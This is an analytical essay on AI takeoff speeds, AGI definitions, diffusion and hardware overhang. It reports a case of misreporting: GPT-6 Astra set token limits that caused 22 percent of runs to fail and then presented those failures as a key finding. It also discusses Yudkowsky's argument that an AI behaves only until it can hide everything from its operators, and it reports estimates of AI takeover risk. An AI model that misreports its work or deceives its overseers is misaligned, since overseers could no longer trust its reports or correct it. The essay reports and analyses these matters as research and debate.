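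The first step is hard to deny, since almost every machine has a worse predecessor, but the argument depends mostly on the second. A bridge that reaches 95 percent of the way across a river is only slightly worse than a finished one, but nobody can drive across it. Christiano has to claim that AI and most other inventions are not like this. He accepts that nuclear weapons are a large exception.

Christiano's growth test, which requires a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, can be restated in annual rates. To double in T years, output must grow each year by

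g = 2^(1/T) − 1

which is about 19 percent for four years and 100 percent for one. The same idea implies an eight-year doubling (9 percent a year) before a two-year one (41 percent). World output currently takes about 25 years to double, which is just under 3 percent a year.

A takeoff can be very quick and still count as slow under Christiano's definition. Suppose growth starts at 3 percent a year and doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and then 192 percent. The world goes from ordinary growth to annual doublings in about five years. The takeoff is still slow, because output more than doubles over the four years in which growth goes from 6 to 48 percent, before it first doubles within a single year. If growth triples every year instead, output rises by only about 60 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is fast.

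The word "slow" can also mislead people about dates. In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI changes the world sooner than in a fast one, because weaker systems already matter. The *LessWrong* post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people mistake Christiano's claim about smoothness for one about dates, and suggests calling takeoffs "smooth" or "sharp".

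### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* almost line by line and then argued with Christiano directly. He accepted that powerful AI would have predecessors, but he thought a predecessor with 95 percent of the technology might have almost none of the impact. He argued that nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and 10 percent as many transactions, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly at a fifth of the speed of the final aircraft.

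Christiano replied that such jumps happen where few people are trying. He thought Go programs leaped ahead because the work moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even this leap equalled only a few years of earlier progress. He expected trillions of dollars to go into AI before it became powerful enough to end the world, which would leave few easy gains for a newcomer. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if investment went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

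Yudkowsky doubted that money would go to the right project. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny share of world spending on transport, and the first nuclear reactor was a tiny share of military research. Similarly, a trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive prototype was a cheap project at the edge of the field. This is a real weakness in Christiano's argument, because investors only fill the gaps they know about. But the decisive idea would have to stay cheap and overlooked while thousands of well-funded researchers looked for ideas like it, which becomes somewhat less likely each year they search.

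Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what to measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates Yudkowsky's point with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The rate of progress is the same throughout, but nobody knows in advance where on the curve the important events will come. Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky named a quantity he did care about, such as the number of jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, Christiano would predict gradual progress in that too. This makes Christiano's view easier to test, though it does not show which level of ability is dangerous.

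Yudkowsky's objection about deception is arguably better. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because it expects its operators to catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. Its behaviour then changes all at once, even though its ability to hide may have improved smoothly. Christiano's economic argument does not cover this case, because it depends on people seeing and using what an AI can do. Gradual progress might still produce a warning if weaker systems try to deceive people and fail, but Yudkowsky expected developers to misread such failures and to be pleased when the next system stopped doing things they could detect.

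Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre one might come only a month earlier, or an hour. Christiano expected AI to be contributing at roughly the speed of human researchers when it overtook them, so the first doubling of its impact would take about a year and later doublings would be shorter. He thought takeoff could be sudden if people refused to use AI for AI research, let its abilities build up, and then changed their minds.

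Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, because both expected fairly steady progress until shortly before the end. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Yudkowsky gave AI a somewhat higher chance of winning it within a few years than Christiano did, and the essay suggested moving a little towards Yudkowsky's view if that happened. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, earlier than Christiano had thought likely. But a slightly worse version did come first, when an AI from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard the year before, also sooner than he expected.

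The essay concludes that Christiano had the stronger argument overall. Coding assistants already helped AI researchers a little in 2021, so Yudkowsky had to suppose that further improvements would give almost no extra help for a while and then nearly all of it at once. That is possible, but it needs specific evidence, which general examples of jumps in other fields don't provide.

### Expecting danger soon

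None of this makes gradualists optimistic. Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person would have as little hope of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

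His reasons fit a gradual view quite well. Gibbs's *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026) quotes him as saying that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming and looked roughly like what one might expect shortly before something really bad. Someone who believes in a sudden arrival would not count on such a warning period. But warnings help only if people use the time they provide, and people may struggle to agree on anything when the world is already changing quickly.

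Christiano's latest estimates are harder to reconcile with his growth test. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. At 3 percent a year, world output grows by only about 13 percent in four years. If superintelligence arrived that soon and output then began to double every year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. The takeoff could pass his test only if the economy took several more years to respond. Slightly weaker AI systems would still have come first, as he predicted in 2018, but too briefly to transform the economy.

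## The case that there is no threshold to cross

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what the world will look like just before powerful AI exists, but both expect its arrival to matter enormously. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not think AGI will be an important event. After several commentators called OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied with *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that if a company announces it has built AGI, nobody will have reason to do anything differently.

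Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, because nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else. The bomb also immediately helped end a war and changed relations between states. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and its arrival to have no immediate effect.

So far, people have disagreed about whether AGI has arrived, as they did not about the first nuclear explosion. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, lists serious claims made in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that it had, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Greg Brockman made the same claim when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Two months later, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called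 Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, under a definition that leaves out physical work and most actual jobs.

The claim about immediate effects depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and institutions. A firm that wants to use a new model has to find or build a suitable product, train its staff, reorganise their work and comply with the law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 percent, and it was remarkable because it lasted for decades. They also expect that the parts of the economy AI helps least will hold back the rest. If AI did 80 percent of the work on a project a thousand times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only about five times faster.

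For the same reason, they doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. They expect rivals to catch up within months, and a lead of a few months matters little if putting the technology to use takes decades. Rivals do seem to catch up quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best model anyone can download scored about as well on cybersecurity as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. But a six-month lead could matter a great deal if AI spread much faster than electricity did.

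### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is what it can change in the world. Power depends on the access people give it. One of Mollick's experiments is a small example. He told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, then asked whether it could start sending them requests for records. Mollick told it to stop at a demonstration, which reduced its power without changing its capability.

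This distinction is harder to maintain for some abilities than for others. An AI that is good at breaking into computers can get access that nobody gave it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported signs in July that AI was finding software vulnerabilities at scale. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have strong business reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. This prediction about how companies will behave is more doubtful than their point that nobody can agree on when AGI has arrived.

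### Uneven abilities

Toner explains that AI can meet some definitions of AGI without meeting others because its abilities have developed unevenly. If it had progressed from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met most definitions at about the same time.

GPT-6 Astra, for example, was much better at some tasks than others. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that it scored 98 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can use ordinary computer programs. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, it won 98 percent of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17 percent at the hardest, where Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best human players win about 85 percent. No model was best at everything that September. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,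 but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 was still ahead at software.

Tests of this kind mostly cover work that is easy to grade, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried models on its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would have, and one attempt at each task without human help.

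Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. They warn that this does not put AI two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

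Epoch AI tested six newer models in November. Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would probably be poor judges of when a person needs to step in.

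Epoch is one small organisation with a short list of tasks, and another employer might get quite different percentages. Even so, the 17-point gap means that two models can look equally good on a broad set of tests but differ a lot in how useful they are.

Results on paid freelance work are similar, but they are improving rapidly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI completes a real project at least as well as a professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

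### How one trend gives several dates

Uneven abilities can put the date of human-level AI years earlier or later, depending on the definition. Suppose that 100 is the level of a competent professional, and that AI has five abilities which improve at different but steady rates. An ability that starts at s and gains r points a year reaches 100 after

t = (100 − s) / r

years. The numbers here are invented:

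| Ability | Score now | Points gained per year | Years to reach 100 | Score after 2.5 years | Score after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 30 | 0.3 | 165 | 390 |
| Programming | 80 | 20 | 1 | 130 | 280 |
| Writing | 70 | 12 | 2.5 | 100 | 190 |
| Judgement | 40 | 10 | 6 | 65 | 140 |
| Learning on the job | 20 | 8 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 60 | 16 | 2.5 | 100 | 220 |

People who agree about every number in the table could still disagree about when the AI reaches human level. Someone who goes by its average ability would say after two and a half years. Someone who requires human level on every ability would say year ten, and someone who thinks learning on the job should not count would say year six.

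When the AI reaches human level on average, it is still less than half as good as a professional at learning on the job. By the time it reaches human level on everything, its average score is 220. So the first AI to pass the strict definition would be far above human level at most things, and there may never be an AI that is simply about as capable as a person.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the date is partly a matter of definition. Year ten could still bring a sudden change, because learning on the job could make the other four abilities much more useful, as Patel argued in June 2025. Learning may plausibly be the slowest ability to develop, since Epoch AI found in July 2026 that models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it.

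### Grades instead of a threshold

Some researchers rate AI on a scale instead of asking whether or not it has reached human level. A 2023 Google DeepMind paper, which METR's *AGI* summarises, proposes five levels. At the lowest, "Emerging", an AI matches unskilled people across a broad range of non-physical tasks. The next three levels require it to match the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. At the top level, "Superhuman", it outperforms all of them. The paper placed the ChatGPT of its time at the lowest level. It grades narrow systems separately, so a chess program can be superhuman without being general.

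*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, gives AI systems a percentage score by comparing them with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 percent. GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

Because each ability has a maximum score, being superhuman at mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory. If we cap the scores in the table at 100 in the same way, the average after two and a half years is 81 instead of 100, and it reaches 100 only in year ten. But an AI can have a serious gap despite a high average. It could get 90 percent by being slightly below human level at everything, or by being perfect at nine abilities and scoring zero on the tenth. A reader's comment on the post by Hong and colleagues cites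 a method that penalises uneven profiles and lowers GPT-5's score from 57 percent to about 24 percent.

Grades are better than a single threshold for following progress, but somebody still has to choose which abilities to grade and how to weight them. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to definitions that rely on benchmarks, because developers will train models to do well on the tests without making them more useful.

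A definition could instead refer to effects on the world. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such systems would matter but argue that this definition describes the state of the world and not just the AI. For example, an AI cannot outperform medical researchers if nobody lets it run large experiments on people. We might therefore not find out that an AI met the definition until long after its release.

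### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a precise definition of AGI because their contract depended on it. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed.

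In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a strange substitute, because a very popular advertising product might pass the test while an AI that cured diseases for free would fail.

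Before October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that it would do so too early. On 28 October OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. A lot still depended on it:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure's position as the exclusive cloud for OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
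- The revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

The companies had already agreed that Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models built after AGI.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause had been dropped, and The Decoder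 reported that it had.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. That was wrong for Microsoft at the time, but only because a clause in its contract with OpenAI gave the declaration consequences. The declaration stopped mattering when the two companies removed the clause. They had other reasons to renegotiate, since OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell through any cloud provider, so the change is only weak evidence about how AI will develop. It does suggest that even two companies with billions of dollars at stake found fixed dates more workable than a test for AGI.

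### How fast AI is spreading

AI has more than a billion users and has spread much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. The price of AI is also falling, by a factor of 13 each year according to Epoch AI's September estimate. At that rate, work that cost $1,000 would cost about $77 a year later and $6 the year after that.

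The effect on jobs is much smaller. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. The count may include layoffs that companies would have made anyway, and it would miss any hiring they avoided by using AI. Even at $68 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue would still be less than 0.1 percent of world output.

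Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have been too pessimistic about how quickly people would start using AI. Electricity needed new wiring and redesigned factories, whereas most AI users already had a phone or computer. Their claim that reorganising work takes much longer has held up better so far. Hong and colleagues suggest that the economic effects lag behind test results partly because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that is only 65 percent good enough. If that is the main obstacle, better models could remove it faster than companies could retrain their staff or rewrite procedures. Slow effects today would then be a poor guide to how quickly later models spread.

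### Thresholds that could still matter

Narayanan and Kapoor allow one possible exception, which is self-improving AI. They think many bottlenecks will limit how much AI can speed up AI research, but they admit they could be wrong. In that case, self-improving AI might cause "some discontinuities in impact", even if most of the economy adopted it slowly, and they want early-warning systems for it. They add that no definition of AGI would identify when AI becomes able to improve itself, because an AI could meet the definition while being far from that ability, or have the ability without meeting the definition.

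This is a large concession, since Good and Yudkowsky based much of their case for a sudden arrival on self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think that "AGI" is the wrong name for a threshold, but they don't give good reasons to think that there are no thresholds.

Toner comes to a similar conclusion. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which gave a useful sense of direction when AI was far from all of them. Now that AI has met some definitions and not others, she thinks people who expect a sudden change should name what they think will cause it. She suggests four possibilities: AI that fully automates AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that deserves moral consideration.

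Not all of these thresholds would be visible or have immediate effects. People would probably notice AI becoming self-sufficient, because it would have to run power stations and chip factories. But an AI could become conscious without anybody noticing or the economy changing, and how people treated it would still matter a great deal. A threshold can therefore be important even if it fails both of Narayanan and Kapoor's tests.

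Automated research is the clearest challenge to their argument about diffusion, because an AI company can use its own models without waiting for the rest of the economy. But research might not be automated all at once. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, so outsiders could in principle watch the ratings rise.

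Adaptability could also produce a jump if many tasks depend on the same improvement. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Each task has a small threshold like this, above which the AI can take over and a person no longer has to check everything. If tasks cross their thresholds at very different times, their total effect will be gradual. But if, say, 600 out of 1,000 tasks need the same improvement in judgement or learning, a modest gain could make all 600 ready for automation within a few months, even though the underlying ability had improved smoothly.

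## The case that spare hardware decides how sudden the arrival is

Once an AI can do a job, the effect depends partly on how many copies of it people can run. One copy would change very little, but ten million might change a great deal within weeks. Some researchers therefore think the stock of computer chips will determine how sudden the arrival of human-level AI is.

The idea grew out of an older argument that used hardware to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In 1998 Moravec estimated that a computer would need 100 million MIPS to match the brain, and he thought weak computers had held AI back for decades. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers moved from a few expensive machines to many cheap ones, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec considered barely enough for an insect. After 1990 that speed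 doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. Chess programs improved steadily throughout, because computer companies kept lending their best machines to the programmers.

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that slowly floods as computing power rises. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and social skills and hand-eye coordination were on the peaks. In this picture, machines match human abilities one at a time.

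His timing holds up quite well, since a gaming graphics card can now do about as many operations per second as he thought a brain needed. But he was wrong about how much people would spend. He doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person, so he expected human-like machines to make economic sense only once a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Companies can justify spending this much because one trained model serves millions of customers.

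### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, turned the hardware argument around. As they state it, the argument is that computers more powerful than the brain will become cheap within several decades, and somebody will probably write the software within another two decades, so human-level AI should exist before 2060. Critics usually reply that owning a fast computer does not tell anyone how to program it.

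Shulman and Sandberg thought the critics had a point. Sandberg (2010) explains in *Why early singularities are softer* that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Some ideas may have to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten. Shulman and Sandberg then asked what would happen to the hardware during a long wait for the software.

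If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. It will take up most of the machines they have, and they will be able to add copies only as fast as they can get more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, computers will keep improving for years after they are powerful enough to run a human-level AI. When researchers find the right program, they will have enough hardware to run many copies, or a much faster or larger version, almost immediately.

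A simple formula shows how much the wait matters. If the compute a project can afford grows by a factor g each year, and the software arrives d years after the project could first afford to run one copy, the project can start with

N = g^d

copies. Suppose that compute doubles every two years, so that g is about 1.41. If the software is ready on time, the project starts with one copy and has 32 after ten years. If the software is ten years late, it has 32 on the first day. With compute tripling every year, a ten-year delay would give it about 59,000.

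Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early, gradual change, and pessimists a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a change that was both late and smooth. He also thought the late, sharp change was more dangerous, because few people would be ready for a breakthrough after years of disappointing progress. He considered slowing the improvement of computer chips to prevent this, but asked who would want to do that.

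The argument leaves out the fact that training an AI takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 chips to train GPT-4 but could run it on about eight. If so, the training cluster could have run 1,250 copies as soon as training finished, even if OpenAI had spent everything it had on that cluster. The commenter adds that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computing to train but only three times as much to run, so the cluster needed to train a larger model can run more copies of it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book. A shortage of hardware can therefore delay the first human-level AI, but the hardware used to train it could then run many copies.

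### How many copies there could be

The number of copies that can run at once is

copies = installed compute / compute per copy

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. At a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second per H100, the total is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second. That could run 20 million copies of a human-level AI if each copy needs 10^15 FLOP per second to work at human speed, but only 20 copies if each needs 10^21.

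Both requirements fall within the range researchers have suggested for the human brain. Twenty million copies working around the clock could transform whole industries, but 20 would add only a small office's worth of workers. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, going from 20 copies to 20 million would take about twelve and a half years if the software became no more efficient.

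The size of the fleet is much less uncertain. Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, because new chips take months to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips using 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about twice as fast as the figure above, and real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed. These factors might change the answer severalfold, but the two requirements differ by a factor of a million.

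Uncertainty about how much hardware the first human-level AI will need helps explain some of the disagreement about sudden arrival. If Byrnes is right that it will run on a gaming graphics card, an enormous number of copies will be possible from the start. If it needs a huge cluster, as Greenblatt expects, only a few copies will be able to run at first.

### Whether copying can cause a jump

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* says that diverting existing machines to a new AI "might amplify the impact" of its arrival, but doubts that this could make the arrival sudden. It points out that nearly all software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, yet new programs rarely cause a jump. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of computers, but those computers already have a slightly worse one. Similarly, if human-level AI replaces AI that is nearly as good, there will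 be many copies of AI both before and after the change.

There is also a gap in Shulman and Sandberg's argument, as this reply shows. Even if software is the bottleneck, researchers may need a thousand small improvements rather than one last insight. Each new version can then use all the available hardware, so human-level AI could arrive late but gradually.

AI Impacts accepts that the reply fails if the software improves suddenly. If somebody had written human-level AI when the group published its essay, the program would have been far better than whatever the world's computers were doing at the time, and it might have spread quickly. But the group considers this a jump in software that copying would enlarge, and it still does not think copying can create a jump.

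The audio player is a poor comparison when a small improvement removes the need for a person. Suppose an AI does a job well enough only if somebody checks its work, and each checker can handle ten copies. A firm with 100 checkers can use only 1,000 copies, however many chips it could rent. If the next version is slightly more reliable and no longer needs checking, the firm can run as many copies as it has chips and useful work for. A small improvement in the software could then make the number of copies rise very quickly, and spare hardware would help to create that jump.

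The reply also assumes that the machines were already running slightly worse AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably ran other companies' language models, which fits the assumption, but companies used some of it to choose advertisements and social media posts or to generate video. A human-level AI that took over those chips would be replacing something quite different from a slightly worse version of itself.

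Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI which at first needed a large share of the world's computers might discover better algorithms and chip designs, after which thousands of AIs could run in its place. They note that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there is probably a lot of room for improvement. If AI made such discoveries quickly, the number of chips beforehand would be a poor guide to how many copies would soon be running.

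### Chips that pile up during a pause

"Overhang" is also used for a situation that can arise before human-level AI exists. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for five years while chips keep improving. When the ban ends, companies can immediately train much larger models, and AI might catch up with its old trend in one burst. Some people oppose a pause in AI development for this reason.

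The two meanings of "overhang" are easy to confuse. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short forum post, reports that several friends gave different answers when asked what the term meant. So far, this section has used it to mean machines that could run copies of a finished AI. Opponents of a pause worry about a different overhang, the gap between the largest training run companies have done and the largest they could do if allowed.

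Some people have used the same reasoning to argue for building AI faster. They say that if developers always use most of the available hardware, no surplus can build up. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this argument in 2023 and then hurried to build far more computing hardware. Their criticism seems fair, because the argument for speed depended on hardware being scarce.

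In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman explains that a cap on training compute leads to a burst of progress only if the cap ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and if AI can then catch up with where it would have been. He doubts that it could catch up completely. A training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the company did one of 10^27 a year earlier, and without new models companies would also have less revenue and attract fewer researchers. He suggests raising the cap gradually or replacing it with safety audits, so that larger training runs don't all become legal on the same day.

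The amount of hardware that would accumulate depends on what people buy during the pause. Epoch AI says that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. After five years at that rate, better chips alone would let a company train a model with 3.7 times as much compute for the same money. The world's stock of AI compute has grown much faster because companies have been spending more on chips every year. If it somehow kept tripling every year for five years, it would grow 243-fold. Most of a large overhang would therefore have to come from companies buying chips that the ban stopped them from using for larger training runs.

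Supporters of a pause reply that companies would buy fewer chips during one. With less demand from AI developers, chipmakers would invest less in factories and new designs, and fewer people would enter the field. Opponents answer that a realistic pause would limit only the largest training runs. Companies would still need chips to serve their users, and researchers could still find better algorithms. The opponents are probably right about demand under such a narrow ban, because running models already uses a large share of AI companies' hardware. A ban that also covered chip production would leave much less room for a sudden catch-up when it ended.

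A pause might be worthwhile even if a rapid catch-up follows. Suppose that without a pause AI would become dangerous in four years, and that researchers could spend the last two of those years studying systems just short of that point. If a five-year pause ends in a complete six-month catch-up, AI becomes dangerous after five and a half years, a year and a half later than it would have without the pause. But researchers get less than six months with the systems just short of dangerous, instead of two years. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, AI becomes dangerous after nine years and researchers still get the full two. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable near the end, when researchers have better models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. Anyone who agrees has some reason to worry about a pause that ends in a six-month catch-up, but no reason to object to one after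 which progress resumes at its old rate.

### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, went through several hundred graphs from two collections of data on technological progress for *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He was looking for historical cases in which a steady trend stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, and then caught up rapidly because some important input had kept improving.

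The closest match was the land speed record, which rose steadily until 1939. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the Second World War, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Then progress stopped again. Heninger notes that few people put much money into the record, and that somebody might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

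Other cases looked similar but had different causes. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up with its trend because one new generation of cable needed three simultaneous design changes to work. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient, but people drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Heninger also points to nuclear power, whose supporters say that lighter regulation could make new reactors ten times cheaper but do not claim that prices would fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now.

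He suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to become permanent, or end with stricter rules than before. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and when the halt ended the following year, strict guidelines replaced it. Bans also drive away investors and talent. And if the banned technology accounts for a major share of the demand for its own input, the input improves more slowly too. Fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, but AI accounts for a major share of the demand for the chips it uses.

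A possible exception emerged after Heninger published. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the construction of large warships, and the US Navy grew enormously after the limits ended. Heninger found signs of an overhang in the data for the United States, and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He came to distrust the data, which mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The war was also a more obvious reason for the United States to build ships in the 1940s.

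Heninger concludes that an overhang is possible after a pause in AI but should not be the default expectation. That seems reasonable, but most of the several hundred graphs behind it probably could not have shown an overhang, because very few technologies have stopped for an outside reason while their main input kept improving. The land speed record met those conditions, and it partly caught up. Another difficulty, raised by a reader on the AI Impacts blog, is that many technologies improve mainly through research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause. AI may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

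### Chips in 2026

AI companies have been short of chips for most of 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that supply was tight and that hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. According to the analyst Nick Patience, a survey in November found that usage limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62 percent of companies using Anthropic's Claude, 37 percent of those using ChatGPT and 32 percent of those using Google's Gemini. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, this shortage suggests a gradual arrival.

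But the leading companies already run AI on an enormous scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, used roughly half of its compute that year to run its products, and served about a billion people. That is nearly 1,200 users for each H100 running its products, though not all of them are active at the same time. If each copy of OpenAI's models had needed 10^21 FLOP per second, the company could have served only about one person at a time.

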